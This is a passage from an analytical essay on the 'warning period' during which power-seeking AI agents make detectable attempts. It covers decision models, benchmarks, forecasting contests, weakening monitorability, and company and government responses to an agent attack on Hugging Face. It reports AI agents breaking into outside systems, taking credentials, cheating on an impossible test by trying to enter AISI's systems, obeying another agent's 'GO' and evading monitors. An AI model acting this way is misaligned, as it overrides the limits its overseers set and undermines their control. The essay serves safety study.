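| Doctoral students | 65.8 |
| High-school students | 62.7 |
| Median model | 57.9 |

The median model beat all three groups of people at only one ability, judging whether a text came from a test, from training or from ordinary use. Compared with people, it did worst on questions about itself, where even the weakest human group scored about 50 per cent higher. This fits the forecasting studies, in which models greatly overrated their own chances of success on programming tasks.

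If AI systems learn to recognise watchers before they learn their own limits, they will keep overrating the technical step for a while. In the model, this lengthens the warning period, but not by much. If overconfidence keeps a system trying until its awareness reaches about 0.74, the warning period grows by about seven months from three years at the slow growth rate, and by about five weeks from six months at the fast rate.

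The results on social awareness would be the most useful here, but they are hard to interpret. The median model scored well ahead of the best human group on social awareness as a whole, yet behind people on each of the abilities that make it up. The models are also old, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 among the newest. The questions are short, such as where Sophia thinks Benjamin thinks the turnip is, whereas an agent with a stolen credential would have to work out what a finance department, a cloud provider and perhaps a court would do over several weeks. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't capture long situations that require many of these abilities at once.

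### Forecasting as a closer measure

Predicting world events is closer to what an agent would need. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest at the forecasting site Metaculus between AI bots and ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means the team of the ten best bots did as well as the professionals, and a negative score means it did worse.

| Period | Bots' score against professionals |
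|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance. A trend line drawn in mid-2025 would have shown the bots falling further behind, but within a year they had nearly caught up. Some of the movement is probably noise, because the questions change each season, but the reversal is still a reason to be wary of estimating *g* from a few early measurements.

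A second contest has produced similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters, who are forecasters with outstanding records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing improving machines with a fixed human score from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for the autumn.

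Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, has changed his mind. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, judges that they are now close. (He has been working with an AI forecasting company.)

Together, these results suggest that the best AI systems of 2026 could predict the actions of people and institutions about as well as skilled humans can. Yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July of that year hardly considered that anyone might respond.

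One explanation is that the forecasting bots are specialised, and some combine several models. But the difference in task is probably more important. An agent in the middle of a theft has to think of the question itself, whereas a forecaster is given one. The agent also has to predict how people will respond to its own action, inside a company about which little is public, while a forecaster predicts events that would happen anyway, such as an election.

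If agents already have the knowledge they need to plan better, a short warning period is more likely than their behaviour alone would suggest, because they may only need to get into the habit of using it. Developers encourage that habit whenever they train agents to check their plans for things that could go wrong.

### Weakening oversight

So far the calculation has assumed that people stay equally good at catching agents. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) suggests otherwise. In May, AISI warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless people intervened. It then tested new models before release to track the properties that let people catch an agent doing something undesirable. In December it reported that many of these properties were weakening, some "faster than we anticipated".

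In the decision model, weaker oversight means a lower *c*, the chance that people notice and reverse a grab that works technically. If *c* falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the system has less reason to hold back, so it keeps trying until its awareness reaches about 0.83 instead of 0.65. At the slow rate of growth, the attempts continue for a little over four years instead of three.

This is not good news, because people learn less from each attempt. They now reverse 28 of 50 attempts instead of 36, and 12 attempts succeed instead of 4. If *c* falls below about 0.58, the attempts never stop, so developers get no silent period in which they could still act on what they had learned. A long run of attempts is therefore useful only while most of them fail.

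AISI's finding covers only the part of *c* that depends on how well people and AI monitors can follow what an agent is doing. The counter-reaction also includes invoices, bank records and other companies' security staff, and a model that is harder to monitor doesn't necessarily evade any of these checks.

### Reasons to expect a longer period

Training gives agents much quicker feedback on code than on people, so skill at judging people may lag well behind technical skill. Carlsmith expects that by the time very capable systems exist, people will have much better ways to detect and resist bad behaviour, some of them built with AI. An agent that learned about security from older text will then underestimate these defences.

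Suppose the agent correctly learned that people used to catch half of the grabs that worked technically. It estimates its chance of success at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is above the threshold, so it makes the attempt. But the company has since installed better monitoring and now catches nine in ten, so the true chance is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The agent understood people well but misjudged its chances because its information was out of date. Developers could extend the warning period this way each time they improve their defences, provided the agents don't learn of the improvement.

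#### Many models at once

AI systems also don't share a single level of awareness that rises over time. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, an essay named after a video-game player famous for charging in before his team was ready, argues that a premature attack by a foolish AI can ruin the plans of cleverer ones. It points out that highly intelligent people also do foolish things, and argues that there is no reason to expect AI systems to stop doing them as they improve.

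The bots on Metaculus show how widely AI systems can differ in forecasting skill. In summer 2026, the ten best nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08, about the same as the best bots two years earlier.

If agents' awareness in the decision model is spread evenly from 0.2 below the average to 0.2 above it, the last clumsy attempts come when the average reaches 0.85. With a starting average of 0.2, the period lasts a little over four years at the slow rate, compared with three years without the spread, and nearly nine months at the fast rate, compared with six. The attempts also become rarer towards the end instead of stopping all at once, so somebody counting them has a chance to notice the decline and ask why.

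This depends on the agents making different mistakes. Thousands of copies of one model may all remember the finance department or all forget it. Hubinger expected most advanced systems to be near-copies of one another. The Hugging Face agents came almost entirely from one model, and most of those that had a chance to join the attack did.

#### Old models in new jobs

Companies often keep using a cheaper or older model after a better one comes out. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from Claude Haiku 4.5, when Anthropic already had far more capable models. Models that anyone can download also trail the leading ones. UK AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

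If open models trail the leading models in awareness by as much as they do in hacking skill, they would keep making clumsy attempts for some months after the leading models had stopped. With fast growth, that could double the length of the warning period. But it wouldn't give developers longer to fix the problem, because more aware models would already be in use. A failure by an older model during those months would be useful mainly as evidence about the newer models, and only if they share its aims.

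Capable models were still making conspicuous mistakes in 2026. AISI describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. The model was so persistent in trying to cheat that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Known real-world break-ins suggest that the warning period has lasted at least six months. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's systems in January 2026, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. These cases don't yet give an upper limit. The low attack rates of Anthropic's later models could mean that the period is ending, or that the company has fixed something.

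### Measuring the gap directly

A better measurement would compare what an agent expects people to do with what they actually do, for the same power grab. In a simulated company, researchers could leave a credential where the agent will find it, and ask the agent for two estimates: the chance that the credential works, *s*, and the chance that it ends up keeping the machines, *p*. They could measure *c* by having people stage similar thefts without telling the finance department when to expect them. The agent's awareness is then

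*a* = (1 − *p*/*s*) / *c*.

If the agent puts *s* at 0.8 and *p* at 0.62, and the staff catch nine in ten, its awareness is 0.25.

The question itself reminds the agent about the staff. Forecasting contests have the same flaw, and so does the test that Barkan and colleagues proposed, in which models would predict whether they could get harmful code past a monitor. The length of the warning period depends on what an agent considers without being prompted, and these methods only measure what it knows when asked.

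Researchers can get around this by watching what the agent does in a version of the test that separates blunders from gambles. They give half of the copies the truthful reminder about the staff, and the other half an equally long note about something irrelevant, such as office opening hours. Suppose 40 per cent of the copies with the irrelevant note take the credential, and 10 per cent of those with the reminder do. The 30-point difference comes from agents that had left the staff out of their plans. If the figures for the next model are 12 and 10 per cent, most of the agents now remember the staff without help and the warning period is nearly over, although the same share as before still take the credential despite the reminder.

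The reminder might also make an agent suspect a test, so researchers would have to check whether suspicion differs between the two groups. Varying the setting would help, because an agent may remember the finance department but forget the cloud provider.

This comparison would estimate the gap better than any existing benchmark because it measures both abilities in the same agent. The warning period starts with the first model that takes the credential and ends with the first for which the reminder makes no difference. Developers that have kept their old models could run the comparison on every release of the past few years to see how quickly the difference has been shrinking, without waiting for another incident.

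## What developers and governments do after a warning

Even a clear, timely warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. Carlsmith's third reason for doubting that warning shots are enough is that some developers may continue even when the danger is widely known, because they think the risk is small or have something to gain by taking it. Carlsmith finds it plausible that nearly all cautious developers will one day know that certain very capable agents tend to seek power, and that other people will use those agents anyway. The cautious developers would then be under pressure to use them too.

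He thinks people will be tempted to deploy systems that work well, and doesn't expect anyone to deploy one that is obviously failing. In his analogy, scientists breed chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and can design vaccines, plan election campaigns and make a billion dollars. The chimps would seize power in some circumstances if it got them more food. Even people who knew this would find it hard to leave the chimps in the laboratory during a pandemic.

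### The climate comparison

Carlsmith compares the response to warnings about AI with the response to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. Governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. When he wrote in 2021, the problem was still getting worse. He blames this partly on the number of countries and companies involved, some of which deny the evidence, and partly on the fact that those who cause the harm don't suffer most of it.

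He admits that AI differs from climate change in many ways. Harm from AI could be more immediate and direct, and it could be easier to establish who caused it. The Hugging Face attack had all these features, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents within ten days. There are also far fewer frontier AI companies than users of fossil fuels. But people have had decades to act on climate change, while the warning period for AI could last only months.

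### How a race can survive a warning

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a well-known puzzle in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Suppose companies A and B can each pause or race, and each company that races does harm *h* to both of them. With invented numbers, company A's results are:

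| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3 | −*h* |
| A races | 5 − *h* | 1 − 2*h* |

If *h* is 0.5, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. They both race and get 0, although they would each get 3 if both paused. Suppose a warning shot convinces them that racing is nearly twice as dangerous, so *h* is 0.9. Racing is still better for each of them, and they each get −0.8. A company will pause regardless of what the other does only if *h* is above 2.

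So a warning can persuade everyone without changing what they do. It does make an agreement easier to enforce. To keep both companies from racing, the penalty must be above 1.5 before the warning but only above 1.1 after it.

### Eight conditions for a warning that works

The 2026 essay arguing for a halt to developing more capable AI proposes eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to effective action. It applies them to pandemics, military uses of AI and attacks on infrastructure, and leaves AI systems that escape human control for later work. The grades below for the Hugging Face attack therefore do not come from the essay.

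| Condition | What it requires | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible enough to expect | Pass |
| Timely | It happens while people can still prevent the worst | Pass |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Uncertain |
| Sudden | It happens fast enough for people to experience it as a single moment | Pass |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to make them reconsider | Uncertain |
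| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did | Pass |
| Producing backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Uncertain |
| Response available | A workable policy already has well-placed supporters | Pass for repairs, fail for slowing down |

The attack was much easier to attribute than a pandemic would be, because OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. People still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and proving that an AI had helped design a virus would be even harder.

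It is less clear that the attack was visceral. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", but nobody died and no public service stopped working. The essay contrasts the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which caused petrol shortages in the United States, with attacks that cut power to parts of Ukraine for a few hours and made little lasting impression outside the security world. Most people noticed the Hugging Face attack even less than those power cuts.

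Whether the attack was unexpected depends on the audience. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about it was new and that the interesting question is why this one had an effect. People who had followed earlier experiments had less reason to change their minds than people who had assumed such things happened only in fiction. Anthropic and Meta disclosed further incidents within weeks, which could have reinforced the warning or made such incidents seem normal.

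Backlash is the hardest condition to grade. States and members of Congress turned against OpenAI, but in the week after the disclosure Altman was in Washington pressing for a quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). The alarm can also increase the use of AI. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

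The essay omits the last condition from its grading. That condition matters a great deal here because developers already knew how to isolate a test environment or monitor an agent, but nobody had a way to slow the whole field.

### What the companies changed

The day before OpenAI disclosed the attack, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes its response to a smaller warning. A model that staff were using for long tasks had failed in unexpected ways. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Proponents of the early-warning argument expect this kind of response. But OpenAI was not running its monitors of written reasoning on the ExploitGym tests, which involved the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

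After the attack, OpenAI called it a warning shot "for us and for the world". Some of its new training addresses what went wrong in July. To deal with impossible tasks, OpenAI rewards agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. It also trains them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them, since one agent had taken another's "GO" as permission.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out new rules for monitoring all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After one of the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June, before this rule, on-call staff had let a flagged run continue.

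The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A rival with the same computers and no monitoring could therefore do a fifth more of that work, which is the kind of competitive pressure Carlsmith describes.

Anthropic also made changes after its own incidents. It says it paused hacking tests of unreleased models, then resumed them with a program that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. It paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It now asks outside testers to check that each task is solvable, and to give a model instructions such as "do not access the internet" instead of telling it that it has no access. In October, after finding more cases, it suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. Both companies have since embedded outside evaluators, so the next investigation shouldn't have to begin by negotiating access.

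### What employees and governments did

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduces it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatories. They warn that AI research may soon be largely automated and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They say each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

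The letter doesn't mention Hugging Face, and it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the tools are for use "if it ever becomes necessary". This restraint probably helped the letter attract support. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories in akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), were anonymous.

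Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the letter is too soft. He argues that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz agrees that the letter understates the danger but thinks a blunter one would have had fewer signatures.

State governments focused on OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that demanded an explanation of the attack. In August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena.

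California went furthest, suing OpenAI on November 16. The state began investigating after the attack, which it now calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It claims that OpenAI deceived the public about its safeguards and that the company's practices are a public nuisance. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI said that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

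California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. Eighty violations would come to $200,000, far less than the $4 million to $15 million that experts think OpenAI spent on computing for its own investigation. A court could count the violations differently. The state has also asked for an order to change OpenAI's practices, which may matter more than the penalties because it could bind the company even when competition gives it a reason to be less careful.

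Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most drastic response. Their bill, summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban AI systems able to match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would pause advanced development until a new federal agency had rules in place. The agency would supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown, and people who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison. The bill has not passed. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, notes that employees of several AI companies support it but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

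### Because of the incidents, or only after them

Not all of these responses are evidence that the warning worked. Some would probably have happened anyway, and some of the changes that companies described after the incidents had begun before them.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Link to the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments for a month | April | None, since it came first |
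| OpenAI halts research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | July | Direct |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | July 28 | Unclear |
| OpenAI monitors all use of its Astra model with tools | August | Mainly Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI's wider monitoring of training and tests | August | Partly direct |
| Anthropic blocks escape attempts during hacking tests | August | Direct |
| Alabama's subpoena | August 24 | Direct |
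| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 23 | Partly direct |
| California's suit | November 16 | Direct |

OpenAI's changes are hard to classify because it had two reasons for them. While investigating the attack, it also found that Astra, a model not involved in the attack, might be dangerously good at hacking. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent.

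The attack may have won the letter more signatures without being the reason for it. When Anthropic endorsed the letter, it cited its own June research on AI systems that improve themselves, so part of the motive came before the attack. But one signatory at OpenAI wrote that recent events had shown a need to put more into alignment.

Sanders and Casar announced their bill after a string of AI-powered cyberattacks, according to *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026). Sanders had already called for a moratorium on building data centres, so the attacks probably affected the bill's timing and content more than his general view.

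Anthropic's work in April is the clearest case of a developer making changes without a public incident to prompt them. Its monitors could no longer keep up with the number of new training environments, so it rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems. In the same month, it began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where the incidents happened. The warning was therefore useful even to a developer already trying to fix related problems.

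### Whether development slowed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its next models for two weeks, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Forlini reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety, and that work on products continued. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it was slowing the release of Astra, which came out on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had never given a release date, so nobody outside the company can say how long the delay was.

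Anthropic had said in August that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. It did pause some training, but Axios concluded in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and again in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts lasted would depend partly on market pressure. He also thought that more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused, so competition for staff can favour caution.

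In the model of the warning period, a two-week halt to all progress would hold back awareness of the counter-reaction by about 0.03 at the fast rate, and the real pause covered only part of one company's work. The pause may still have been worthwhile, since OpenAI used it to strengthen its test environments, but it added very little time for finding out why agents seek access they shouldn't have. Astra, released soon afterwards, did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in UK AISI's attack simulations, though its results are hard to interpret.

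In a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". A few days earlier, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had asked the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). In the two-company example, that agreement would let both companies get 3.

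The companies moved fastest where they could act alone. Carlsmith, crediting Garfinkel, notes that some decisions, such as recalling a product, can be quick. OpenAI could lock away a model or close a network connection within days. Slowing the whole field requires rivals to act together. By December, they had agreed that they might need a way to do this, but they had not begun a coordinated slowdown.

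### Deciding the response in advance

Developers and governments can respond better to a warning if they agree on the response before it comes. After an incident, a developer knows how much a pause will cost and whose model is at fault, and both give it reasons to interpret the evidence in its own favor. A developer that sets its rules earlier doesn't yet know whether they will count against it. Preparation also matters because a warning can lead to a bad response, such as a rushed law or more spending on the AI race.

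The record of such commitments is mixed. OpenAI's safety policy, mostly written in 2023, committed it to pausing development of any model that reached its "critical" level of risk. OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra when it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level, but it has also been rewriting the policy. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports, five months before the attack. A company can drop a promise it made only to itself, so a court order or a law would be a stronger commitment.

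#### Lists of warning signs

Intelligence analysts watching for a surprise attack often list in advance the signs they would expect to see, such as troops losing their leave or fuel moving to the border, so that they don't explain away each sign as it appears. An AI developer could do the same. Its list might include an agent using a credential after being told not to, contacting other agents through an unapproved channel, or altering the record of its actions. The developer would also decide in advance how to respond to each sign or combination of signs.

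Long lists of warning signs produce false alarms. Suppose a list has 20 signs, and a harmless system has a 5 per cent chance of showing each one in a year. The system then has a 64 per cent chance of showing at least one. If the developer acts only when three or more appear, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 8 per cent. A dangerous system with a 30 per cent chance of showing each sign would still set off the alarm 96 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented and assume that the signs are independent. In practice, one misconfigured test could produce several signs at once.

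A list also covers only what its makers thought of, and OpenAI expects that future incidents may not resemble this one. A developer would need to let staff act on something that isn't on the list. It would also need to keep some of the signs out of training, for the same reason it needs a detector it never trains against.

#### Crying wolf

Conversely, people who want a response may exaggerate weak signals. Some writers on AI safety worry that the public will stop listening if their field makes too many alarming claims, so they want it to set a higher standard for the demonstrations it publicises. Someone who believes the risk is very large may feel justified in presenting an ambiguous result as clear, or even in arranging an incident. If people found out, they would have good reason to distrust the next warning too.

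Companies have reasons to exaggerate how dangerous their models are, because a frightening model also impresses people. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's disclosure was obviously a publicity announcement first and an apology second. The attack was real, and the later transcripts made it look worse, but his suspicion shows how a company's reputation for promotion can make even a true warning less credible.

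People inside companies also tire of false alarms. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer. OpenAI's 30-minute rule could fail in the same way if most of its alerts turn out to be harmless.

The right threshold for acting on an alert depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Suppose an unnecessary pause in one test does a developer 1 unit of harm and failing to stop a real attack does 200. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds 0.5 per cent. If stopping every training run for a month does 100 units of harm, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent. A developer can therefore pause a single test on weak evidence, but wait until it has reproduced the behaviour before warning the public that a catastrophe is near.
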